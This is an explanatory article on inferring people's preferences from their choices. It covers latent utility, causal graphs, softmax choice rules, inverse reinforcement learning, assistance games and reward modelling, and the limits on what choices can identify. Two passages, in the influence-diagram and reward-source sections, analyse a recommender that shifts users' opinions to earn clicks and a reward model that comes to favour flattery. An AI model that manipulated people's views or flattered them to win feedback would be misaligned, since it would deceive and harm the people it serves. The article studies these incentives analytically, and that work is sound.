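# Inferring a person's preferences from their choices: latent utility as a causal variable and the assumptions it needs

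## What does it mean to treat preferences as a hidden cause of choices?

Preference inference means working out what a person values from what they choose. Economists use it to forecast demand and to judge whether a new policy would leave people better off. Computer scientists use it to build systems that act on someone's behalf when nobody can specify the system's goal exactly in advance. Much of the work in both fields assumes that a person has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person values it. On this view, the utility function and the available options together cause the person's choices, so an observer who can't see the function can still infer it from enough choices.

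*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) gives an example from the wine trade. It models a customer's utility for a wine as the sum of several terms: the wine's recorded attributes, weighted by that customer's tastes; its general popularity; unrecorded features such as the prestige of its region; and a random shock. The utilities are not observed, so the paper infers them from rankings of wines.

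Treating preferences as a hidden cause of choices means assuming that a person's utility function exists before the choice, produces it, and would have been the same had the person faced different options. This is a stronger claim than treating the utility function as a summary of past choices. Whether people have anything like such a utility function is a separate and contested question.

### Two replies and a graph

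Suppose an AI assistant offers a person two replies at each turn, such as a short one and a long one, and the person picks one. Three variables describe a turn. The *menu* is the pair of replies, along with the accompanying prompt and conversation. The *choice* is the reply the person picks. The *latent utility*, written θ, is how much the person values each possible reply. The assistant's logs record the menu and the choice but not θ, so θ is a latent variable, meaning that it is in the model but not in the data.

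A causal graph shows variables as points and direct causes as arrows. The simplest graph of a turn has two arrows, one from θ to the choice and one from the menu to the choice. Leaving out other arrows makes three assumptions, each of which could be false. The person's values don't influence which replies the assistant offers (no arrow from θ to the menu), reading the replies doesn't change those values (no arrow from the menu to θ), and no other variable directly affects both the menu and the choice.

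The arrows summarize a structural causal model, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines as one function for each variable inside the model, plus a probability distribution over the background factors outside it. Here the choice is a function of the menu, θ and an error term ε that covers passing influences such as tiredness or a slip of the finger. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Formally, it replaces the variable's function with a new one and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An operator who draws the two replies at random intervenes on the menu. Nobody can intervene on θ in this way, and the nearest equivalent is changing the person's mind.

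Observing that a variable has a certain value and setting it to that value can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a clinic that has two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients' ages are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and are evenly distributed. Doctors give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if they are younger than 0.4, while those on treatment 1 recover only if they are younger than 0.4 minus a penalty, which we can set at 0.2. Treatment 0 is better, because 40% of patients would recover if everyone received it, against 20% for treatment 1. But in the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovered, since they were all 0.8 or older, while 25% of those on treatment 1 did. An analyst who has the records but not the ages will recommend the worse treatment.

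Age is an *unobserved confounder* in this clinic. When studying preferences, this means an unrecorded factor that affects both the menu a person faces and the choice they make. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of expertise, which affects both the prompts people write and the replies they prefer. Preferences can also be confounders. An online retailer recommends products to suit shoppers' tastes, so those tastes affect both the menu and the choice. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) reports such confounding in widely used datasets. In data on hotel bookings and commuting, correcting for it made people's choices look more consistent with utility maximisation.

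### Two senses of "exogenous"

Whether preferences can be treated as a hidden cause of choices often depends on whether some variable is "exogenous", a word with conflicting definitions even within economics. Because of this conflict, Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, prefers the plainer terms "external" and "internal". Two of the meanings of "exogenous" matter for inferring preferences.

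In the *graph sense*, a variable is exogenous when no other variable in the model causes it, so no arrow points into it. Whether a variable is exogenous therefore depends on the model. For example, rainfall is exogenous in a model of wheat prices but not in a model of the climate.

In the *econometric sense*, X is exogenous in an equation such as Y = bX + ε when it is statistically independent of ε, which stands for every other direct cause of Y. *Regression and Causation* (Chen and Pearl, 2013) gives the ideal randomised experiment as an example, because random assignment makes the treatment independent of every personal characteristic of the subjects. The condition can fail for pay and performance. The average performance of employees who earn a given salary may differ from the performance that would follow if management set someone's salary at that level. Chen and Pearl surveyed six popular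 econometrics textbooks and found that none had separate notation for these two quantities. Elsewhere, Pearl traces the independence condition to the absence of confounding. The clinic's records are confounded, and therefore misleading, because treatment there depends on age, which is part of ε.

In the example of the two replies, the graph sense of exogeneity usually concerns θ and the econometric sense usually concerns the menu. Either can hold without the other. Suppose an operator pools the logs of many users and fits a single average utility to them. The error term then includes how each user's tastes differ from the average. If the assistant tailors its menus to each user, the menu is related to that error, even though every user's θ was settled before the conversation began. So θ is exogenous in the graph sense, but the menu is not exogenous in the econometric sense. Now suppose the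 operator draws every menu at random, but people who read many long replies slowly acquire a taste for them. The menu at each turn is then exogenous in the econometric sense, but θ is not exogenous in the graph sense, because the earlier menus, which are inside the model, affect it.

The claim that an assistant can only learn what a person values, and cannot alter it, requires θ to be exogenous in the graph sense. Fitting a choice model to pooled logs recovers people's utility only if the menu is exogenous in the econometric sense or we have a record of whatever confounds it. A system that learns from its logs while also deciding what to offer next needs both conditions to hold. Stability over time is a separate assumption, since even then a person's tastes can drift for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

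### From utility to probability

The graph shows that θ and the menu jointly produce the choice. It leaves open how. That is the job of a *choice rule*, the assumed link from utility and menu to the probability of each choice. By far the most common one is the softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule. Writing u(x) for the utility that θ assigns to option x:

P(a from the menu) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ exp(β u(x)), where the sum runs over every option x on the menu.

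With two options this becomes the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

The rationality parameter β controls how strongly differences in utility affect the choice probabilities. If the long reply has utility 2, the short one has utility 1, and β = 1, the person picks the long reply with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at β = 5 they pick the long reply more than 99% of the time.

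*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out a derivation of the softmax formula. Each option has a total value u(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is a shock that the person knows and the observer does not. The person always picks the option with the highest total, but the choice looks random to the observer. The person picks the long reply whenever its advantage in utility is larger than the other reply's advantage in ε. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with spread σ, the probability of that choice is exactly the softmax rule, with β = 1/σ.

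In this derivation, the person never errs. They pick the short reply 27% of the time, and each time it is better at that moment for reasons the observer can't see. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2007, treats the same randomness as error, so the long reply was better and the person failed to pick it. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice like this one, but they differ on what would help the person when they pick the short reply.

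A quantity is *identified* when the distribution of the observable data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Heckman's general test is to start with all the models one is willing to consider, discard those that don't fit the data, and check whether the remaining models all give the same value for the quantity of interest. The test can assume infinite data, so identification doesn't depend on sample size. In the same example, if the person picks the long reply 73% of the time, the utility difference must be 1 if one assumes β = 1, and 0.5 if one assumes β = 2. The difference is therefore identified only given a value of β. Heckman also notes that an assumption only just strong enough to identify a quantity can't be tested with the same data, which he thinks many empirical economists have yet to absorb. Here, the choice data can't test the assumed value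 of β because both values fit the 73% perfectly.

### Choices that have consequences

A pick in one turn often affects what comes next. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a *reward* function that scores each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. For the person choosing between the assistant's replies, the state is the conversation so far plus the two replies on offer, the action is the pick, and θ now stands for the reward function.

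Suppose a person chooses between two replies. One is a passable answer, worth 1, after which the conversation ends. The other is a clarifying question, worth 0 in itself, which leads to an answer worth 2 on the next turn. With γ = 0.9, the question has a long-run value of 1.8. The softmax rule now applies to long-run values, so at β = 1 the person picks the question about 69% of the time. An observer who assumed that choices depend only on the immediate value of each reply would wrongly conclude that the person values being asked a question more than getting a passable answer.

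### From psychology to machine learning

The idea began in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed that when people compare two things, each thing produces a somewhat random impression and the stronger impression wins. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the softmax form by assuming that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's work into economics in 1960 and coined the term "random utility maximization". In 1964 a graduate student, Phoebe Cottingham, brought Daniel McFadden data on how the California Department of Transportation chose freeway routes. McFadden built her a model based on Luce's axiom and showed how it connected to the economic theory of choice. His model described individual choices, whereas economists before the 1960s, as McFadden (2000) recalls in *Economic Choices*, had mostly applied their theory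 to market totals, as if a single representative consumer had produced them.

John Rust extended McFadden's model to sequences of choices in 1987. Computer scientists came to the problem separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of extracting the reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts optimally in a Markov decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds good behaviour. A decade later, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a softmax policy by looking for the most random behaviour consistent with an expert's record. Their method was quite different from Rust's, but Rawat and Rust describe the resulting model as very nearly the same. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of uses 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a preference function with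 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Predicting a choice and acting for the person

None of this is necessary for prediction alone. If the operator wants to forecast which reply the person will pick tomorrow, from menus produced the same way as today's, a table of past frequencies is enough. The corresponding method in machine learning is imitation learning, which copies the mapping from states to actions without assuming that the actions serve a goal. Confounding doesn't prevent this kind of prediction either. The clinic's records are useless for choosing a treatment, but they forecast recovery well as long as the same doctors keep prescribing in the same way.

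Economists can forecast the effect of a policy already tried from what happened last time, but they have no such record for a commodity tax that no government has ever levied. They can still work out its effect if they know how buyers and sellers respond to price and the tax works by changing the price. Heckman credits the classic statement of this point to Marschak, in 1953. Rawat and Rust give a modern example. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, with too little variation for past data to show what a cut would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what would happen under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

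An assistant is in Denmark's position when it has to write a reply unlike any in its logs, or book the person a train. It then needs some account of what the person wanted when they made their earlier choices. This is the sense in which Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust describe a demonstration with a simulated four-legged "ant". When researchers disabled two of its legs, a controller trained by imitation failed completely, but a reward function learned by a related method let the ant develop a new crawling gait. A table of how often the person picked each option also doesn't show how much they gain or lose from a choice, which an assistant acting on their behalf needs to know.

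Economists have identified limits to the case for the hidden variable. If past conditions varied enough, a model of behaviour alone can forecast the effects of some changes. Marschak also noted that many decisions need only part of the full structure. To choose between two replies, an assistant needs to know only which has the higher utility, not by how much. Even knowing the structure is not always enough. The tax example works because a tax is a kind of price change and prices had varied before. If a new situation involves something that never varied in the data and has no link to anything that did, Marschak's method gives no answer. For example, an assistant that has only seen a person choose between free replies cannot tell from those choices how much of that person's money to spend.

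## Which causal assumptions do assistance games and reward modelling make?

The graph of a single turn leaves out the assistant's decisions and the objective behind them. *Causal influence diagrams* include both. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used them in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* to compare proposals for building safe AI systems. In two of these proposals, a system learns a person's preferences while acting on that person's behalf. *Reward modelling* trains a scoring function on the person's feedback and rewards the system for scoring well. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) treats the person and the system as partners in a game whose payoff only the person knows. Both diagrams include a node, θ, for the person's preferences, with no arrows into it.

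### Reading a causal influence diagram

In the diagrams, circles are ordinary variables, such as the state of a conversation, squares are an agent's decisions, and diamonds are the rewards whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. Diamonds are usually called "utility nodes", but they represent whatever the agent is pursuing, which need not be what the person values. An arrow into a circle or a diamond stands for a direct cause. An arrow from a variable into a square means that the agent can see that variable when it decides, and the agent can base its decision only on variables with such arrows.

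*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to get clicks. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the posts to the clicks, from the posts to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to the clicks. The system may therefore be able to get more clicks by changing the user's opinions, even if its designers never intended that.

The assumptions of a causal diagram are mostly in the arrows it lacks. Drawing an arrow assumes very little, because it only means that one variable may affect another. Leaving out every path from one variable to another is a much stronger claim, because it means that no intervention on the first could change the second.

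### The reward modelling diagram

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out reward modelling as a research direction. In the example of the two replies, the state S is the conversation so far, the assistant's action A is the pair of replies it writes, and the feedback D is the person's pick. The reward R is a score from a model trained on earlier picks. Feedback can take other forms, such as demonstrations or numerical ratings. With θ for the person's preferences, Everitt and colleagues describe the feedback and the reward at step i with two equations:

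Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; θ)

Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

G is the process by which a person produces feedback, and M is the reward model. Each variable on the right of an equation has an arrow to the variable on the left. So θ and everything the assistant has done so far have arrows to each pick, and the current state and all earlier picks have arrows to each reward. The state and the assistant's action also have arrows to the next state, as in any Markov decision process. θ has no arrow to the reward, so the person's preferences affect what the assistant is rewarded for only through the picks.

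Everitt and colleagues left out a separate node for the reward model to keep the diagram simple, since arrows straight from the picks to the reward show the same influence. They could not also leave out θ, because it explains why one person's picks resemble each other.

Suppose long replies have a utility 1 higher than short ones for half of an assistant's users, and 1 lower for the other half. At β = 1, the first group picks a long reply 73% of the time and the second group 27%. Before seeing any picks, an observer should give a new user a 50% chance of picking the long reply. If the user picks it, there is a 73% chance that they belong to the first group, and the chance that their next pick is also long rises to 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 61%.

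Both picks depend on θ, and the first doesn't cause the second. If the operator had forced every user to take the long reply the first time, the chance of a user picking the long reply the second time would have stayed at 50%. A diagram without θ could reproduce the correlation only with an arrow from one pick to the next, which would wrongly imply that forcing the first pick changes the second. Old picks help predict what the person will want tomorrow only because θ is shared.

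### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call games of this kind *assistance games*. The game consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a probability for each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible values of θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the robot's;
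- a probability distribution P₀ over the first state and θ together, and a discount factor γ.

A single draw from P₀ sets the first state and θ, and θ stays fixed throughout the game. Only the human sees θ, though both players know P₀. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The human can use θ and the whole history of play to choose an action, while the robot can use only the history. Both maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), so their interests don't conflict.

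In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of this game, θ has an arrow to every reward and to every human action. Both players' actions have arrows to the next state. The human's actions also have arrows to the robot's later decisions, because the robot sees them. The rewards have no arrows to the robot's decisions, so the robot may finish the game without knowing how well it did.

The human's actions are decisions in this diagram, so the arrow from θ to each of them means that the human knows θ, which is a strong assumption. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop it and study a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they like. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that a human who knew θ perfectly could tell it to the robot if the game offered enough ways to communicate, so an efficient solution might begin by transmitting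 θ and continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the practical difficulty is that people can't tell the robot θ.

Because the human knows that the robot is learning, the best action in the game can differ from the best action for someone working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an office supplies example. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, someone with θ = 0.49 would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. In the game, two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, for a total of 46.92, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The two totals are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 92θ = 51. The human should therefore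 make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas someone working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The choice rule in an assistance game depends on what the human expects the robot to infer, and a robot that gets this wrong can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes, A or B, from blocks. For a human working alone, the side is the only good place for the next block if the goal is A, while the side and the top are equally good if the goal is B. A robot that assumes the human acts as if alone therefore gives the side move a probability of 1 under A and ½ under B. By Bayes' rule, seeing that move raises its belief in A from b to 2b/(1 + b). A starting belief of 0.2 rises only to 0.33, so the robot still acts on B. If the human wants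 A and the robot's starting belief in A is below 1/3, nothing the human can do will stop it from building B. A robot that expects the human to choose moves with its inference in mind treats the side move as a signal for A and builds A.

### Where the reward comes from

Everitt and colleagues stress that the two diagrams differ in how preferences affect reward. In CIRL, θ determines the reward directly, whereas in reward modelling preferences affect the reward through the feedback.

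Suppose a flattering reply is worth 1 to a person and a plain one is worth 2, but the person picks the flattering one 70% of the time. A reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1 will score the flattering reply ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher, so the assistant's reward favours flattery. In CIRL, the assistant earns 1 for the flattering reply and 2 for the plain one, however often the person picks each. This changes its incentive to influence the feedback, because getting the person to pick a reply more often would not raise the reward for that reply.

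But a CIRL assistant can't see these rewards, so it has to estimate θ from the same picks. If it also assumes the Bradley-Terry rule, it will reach the same wrong conclusion. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the assistant can't learn the link from preferences to feedback inside such a model, because it never observes θ or the rewards. The designer has to supply the link. The direct arrow gives the assistant the right objective, but whether it can pursue that objective depends on the assumed choice rule.

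### Five assumptions

Like the graph of a single turn, these diagrams assume that nothing in the interaction causes θ and that no unrecorded variable affects both the menu and the choice. They also assume that θ stays the same at every time step.

Assuming that θ never changes is stronger than assuming that the interaction can't change it, though a single node without parents represents both assumptions. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let θ take a new value in every round, provided the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They give efficient learning methods for the human and the assistant that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Their assistant has an easier task than the CIRL robot in one respect, because it sees the reward after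 each round.

They also prove that no such guarantee is possible in general if an adversary can choose each θ after watching the earlier rounds. In their example, the human has one of ten preferences in each round but only nine signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant names the preference correctly. In hindsight, a fixed code that left out the rarest preference would have been right at least 90% of the time. But the adversary can always find a preference that the pair will get right at most half the time. This is a worst case, and a person who gradually acquires a taste for an assistant's long replies is not an adversary. Still, the guarantee for the learning methods covers only tastes that change independently of the interaction.

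The assumption about hidden common causes concerns only causes that nobody has recorded or modelled. In CIRL, θ affects later menus, because the robot learns from the human's earlier actions before it acts again, but this is harmless as long as the analyst has a record of those actions. The formal definition also allows θ to be correlated with the first state, since P₀ is a distribution over both. For example, people who like detail might tend to open with long prompts. The robot knows P₀ and can allow for this.

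Two more assumptions don't appear in any diagram, because a diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how they do so or how often each value occurs. One is that the choice rule is known. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve the game without assuming a rational human, but the robot still needs some model of how the human acts.

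The other assumption is that menus vary enough. A common version is *overlap*, or positivity, which means that every relevant combination of person type and menu has some chance of occurring. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* shows that with overlap and no hidden common cause, differences in reward are identified under the Bradley-Terry rule. Literal overlap is unrealistic for text, because almost none of the possible replies will ever appear in the data. The paper therefore assumes overlap in features of the text, such as length and tone.

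| Assumption | In the diagram | What would break it in the example of the two replies |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction doesn't change utility | No arrow into θ | An arrow from menu to θ: reading many long replies gives the person a taste for them |
| Utility is stable over time | One θ for all time steps | A separate θ for each turn: the person goes off long replies during a busy month |
| No hidden common cause | No unrecorded node with arrows to both menu and choice | Arrows from "in a hurry" to both: the person writes a terse prompt, gets terse replies and picks the shorter one |
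| The choice rule is known | Not shown | The assistant assumes that the person picks the more useful reply, but they often pick whichever comes first |
| Menus vary enough | Not shown | Every long reply is also formal, so the picks can't separate a taste for length from a taste for formality |

Experiments with assistance games often satisfy several of these assumptions by design. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with about ten in most earlier work. A simulated builder working alone completed 71% of the house in 200 building actions. Working together, the builder and assistant completed 80%, and the builder needed 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help.

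In these games θ is the plan of the house. The software picks the plan before play, shows it to the builder and hides it from the assistant, so nothing the assistant does can change it. Knowing the plans also lets researchers study how a builder's actions depend on the goal, which they can't do when the goal exists only in someone's head. The results are good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated θ when these conditions hold, but they don't show that the conditions hold for people with goals of their own.

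### What choices can test

The graph implies that a person's choices at different times are independent given θ and the menus. Once we know what someone values and what they are choosing between, their earlier choices don't help us predict the next one. This follows from *d-separation*, the standard rule for reading independence off a causal graph. Two choices can be related because they share the cause θ, or because the first choice affects the next menu. Holding θ and the menus fixed blocks both paths.

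Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL always has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. That belief depends on the human's earlier actions, so we also have to hold it fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the human's action depends only on the state and θ.

Nobody can check the independence directly, because nobody sees θ, but some of its consequences can be tested. If one person faces the same menu many times, θ is the same each time, so their picks should look like independent tosses of a single biased coin, with no more long runs of one answer than the bias would produce by chance. Real conversations rarely allow this test, because the conversation is part of the menu and people remember what they picked.

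A second test needs many people and two separate turns, with the menus drawn at random. People's second picks should not depend on which menu they saw first. If people first shown two long replies are later more likely to pick a long one, the earlier menu has probably changed something in them. The test fails if the analyst groups people by their first pick before comparing them. Someone who turned down an excellent short reply for a mediocre long one probably likes length a great deal, so among people who picked the long reply, the first menu carries information about θ.

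Some models with hidden variables imply no independence among the observed variables but still rule out certain data. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) derives inequalities that the data must satisfy under such models. For example, suppose everyone sees the same menu of two replies twice, with the same choice rule, and half pick the long reply the first time and half the second time. Then at least a quarter must pick it both times, because a shared θ can make two picks more alike but never less. If only 15% do, perhaps because people like a change, the model is wrong. According to *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013), there is no general criterion for finding all the constraints that are not independences.

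A failed test also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. If someone picks the longer reply more times in a row than expected, the cause could be a drifting taste or a mood that lasts an hour. Hidden common causes are the hardest to detect. If the logs contain one turn per person and we don't assume a particular choice rule, any pattern of menus and picks that a common cause could produce could also arise without one. Drawing the menus at random prevents the problem in new data, but it doesn't show whether the old logs had it.

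## How much of a utility function can choices reveal if every assumption holds?

Even if all five assumptions hold for someone choosing between an assistant's replies, and the operator has unlimited data, the choices fit more than one utility function. With one-off choices, only the zero point and the scale are undetermined, which rarely matters for an assistant serving one person. When choices have later consequences, one number for every state is also undetermined, and an assistant that gets those numbers wrong can give bad advice as soon as circumstances change.

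### One-off choices

Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities is

ln(P(a)/P(b)) = β(u(a) − u(b))

The choices therefore reveal only β times each difference in utility. For the person who picks the long reply 73% of the time, that product is 1, which is why β = 1 and β = 2 both fitted earlier. The choices also don't determine the zero point, because adding a constant to every utility, such as turning 2 and 1 into 102 and 101, leaves the differences unchanged.

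Choices identify ratios of utility differences, because β cancels. If the log-odds of choosing a long reply over a medium one are 1, and the log-odds of choosing a medium reply over a short one are 0.5, then going from medium to long raises the person's utility twice as much as going from short to medium.

Without a zero point, the assistant can't tell whether either reply is better than none, unless "no reply" is sometimes an option. Without a scale, it can't compare how strong different people's preferences are. Two users may both pick the long reply 73% of the time, one because they care a lot about length but choose carelessly, the other because they care a little and choose carefully. If the assistant can serve only one of them, it can't tell from their picks who would gain more. Prices can provide a unit for each person. If a long reply costs 10 cents more and the person then picks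 it half the time, the extra length is worth 10 cents to them, whatever β is.

These measurements depend on the person choosing inconsistently. Someone who always picked the better reply would pick the long one every time, whether it was slightly or vastly better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited noisy comparisons reveal more than unlimited noiseless ones, which give only the order of the options. The order isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. To choose between a medium reply for sure and a coin toss between a long and a short one, the assistant has to know the sizes of the gaps in utility between them. Noisy choices reveal these sizes if the noise has the softmax form, but many other kinds of noise would not.

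### Choices in sequence

Economists call models of choices with later consequences *dynamic discrete choice* models. In the earlier example, a clarifying question had a long-run value of 1.8, all of it from the answer that followed. If the question were instead worth 1.8 in itself and the answer worth nothing, the long-run value would still be 1.8, and the person would pick the question just as often. Even an observer who knows that the person looks ahead can't tell whether the person wants the answer or enjoys being asked.

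Value can move between the present and the future like this in any state. To see how, let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of action a in state s, and V(s) the expected value of being in state s before the person knows that turn's random shocks. With s′ for the next state, the model has three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s,a)), where the sum runs over the actions available in s

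P(a in s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s)))

Now take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

The new long-run values are Q(s,a) − h(s) and V(s) − h(s). Substituting V − h and the new reward into the first equation makes the two γE[h(s′)] terms cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) − h(s). In the second equation, lowering every Q in a state by h(s) lowers V by the same amount. In the third, h(s) cancels, so every choice probability stays the same. The two rewards are observationally equivalent, meaning that no amount of data on these choices can distinguish them.

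The extra terms don't affect the person's choices because they cancel from one turn to the next. The person gains γh(s′) on entering state s′ and loses h(s′) on the next turn, which is worth γh(s′) when discounted back to the earlier turn. Over a whole conversation, with h set to 0 where it ends, the extra terms add up to −h for the starting state, which the person's choices can't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) arrived at these terms while working on a different problem, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often add bonuses to a system's reward to speed up training, and the bonuses sometimes change what the system learns to do. Ng and colleagues showed that bonuses of this form, now called *potential shaping*, leave the best behaviour unchanged, and that any other kind may change it unless one assumes more about the environment. In economics, *Identifying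 Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) worked out exactly how much dynamic choices leave undetermined. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity once the transitions, discount factor and scale are given. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, except for rewards in situations that never arise.

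The ambiguity is large, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* by counting the unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns free. When the assistant offers two replies at every turn, k is 2, so half of the unknowns are free.

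Cao and colleagues also prove that for any fixed pattern of choice probabilities above zero, any discount factor and any V, exactly one reward fits. For example, setting V to zero everywhere makes each reward (1/β) ln P(a in s), as if the person never had any reason to think ahead. So choices in a single environment can't refute the model if the reward is unrestricted.

### Two rewards that part ways

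Suppose an app has two buttons, "short" and "long", which set the length of the next reply. It has two states, since the person is reading either a short reply or a long one, and they can click either button in both. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and compare two rewards. The *reading reward* is 1 for each turn spent on a long reply and 0 for each turn spent on a short one. The *clicking reward* is 0.9 for each click on "long" and 0 for each click on "short". Setting h to 1 for a long reply and 0 for a short one turns the reading reward into the clicking reward:

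| Now reading | Click | Reading reward | 0.9h(next) − h(now) | Clicking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | "Short" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short | "Long" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Long | "Short" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Long | "Long" | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Under either reward, clicking "long" is worth 0.9 more in the long run, so the person clicks it 71% of the time.

Then a faulty update swaps the buttons, so that "long" produces a short reply. An assistant that knows about the swap takes over the clicking. If it has learned the reading reward, it always clicks "short", and if it has learned the clicking reward, it always clicks "long". For someone who wants long replies and is now reading a short one, always clicking "short" is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 and always clicking "long" is worth 0.

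Letting the reward depend on the resulting reply as well as on the click doesn't guarantee the right advice after the swap. The assistant could learn "0.9 for each long reply obtained", which gives the right advice. But before the swap nobody clicked "long" and got a short reply, so any value for that event fits the data. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on the next state, data from one environment are compatible with any expected rewards in another for every action whose consequences differ between the two.

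### Uses that survive the ambiguity

These limits often don't matter. Skalse and colleagues consider a data source good enough for a question if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer. The main cases for the app, with γ known and β unknown, are these.

| Question | Do clicks in the original app settle it? |
|---|---|
| How often will the person click "long" next week, with the buttons unchanged? | Yes |
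| What is the best policy with the buttons unchanged? | Yes |
| How much better is one policy than another from the same starting point? | Only once β is known |
| Is the person better off starting with a long reply or a short one? | No |
| What is the best policy after the buttons change? | Not in general |

The fourth question, about welfare, has no answer even though the app stays the same, because starting with a long reply is worth 1 more than starting with a short one under the reading reward, but the two are worth the same under the clicking reward.

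Some forecasts about new conditions are also the same whichever reward is correct, as Rawat and Rust stress. Suppose the operator adds a charge for clicking "long" that lowers the person's utility by 0.5. The long-run advantage of "long" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 under both rewards, so the predicted chance of clicking it is about 60% either way. The forecasts agree because the charge changes the rewards by a known amount and leaves the transitions alone, so the h terms still cancel. But the charge must be expressed in units of utility, which requires either β or past variation in prices.

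### Routes from 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which uses 110 million trips, is a large example of a use that remains valid. It treats each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, with about 200 million states.

Many different rewards would produce the same trips. For example, suppose the reward also included a penalty equivalent to five minutes for entering a district and an equal bonus for leaving it. The total for routes that pass through would not change. For a trip that starts or ends in the district, the total for every possible route would change by the same five minutes, so the best route would stay the best.

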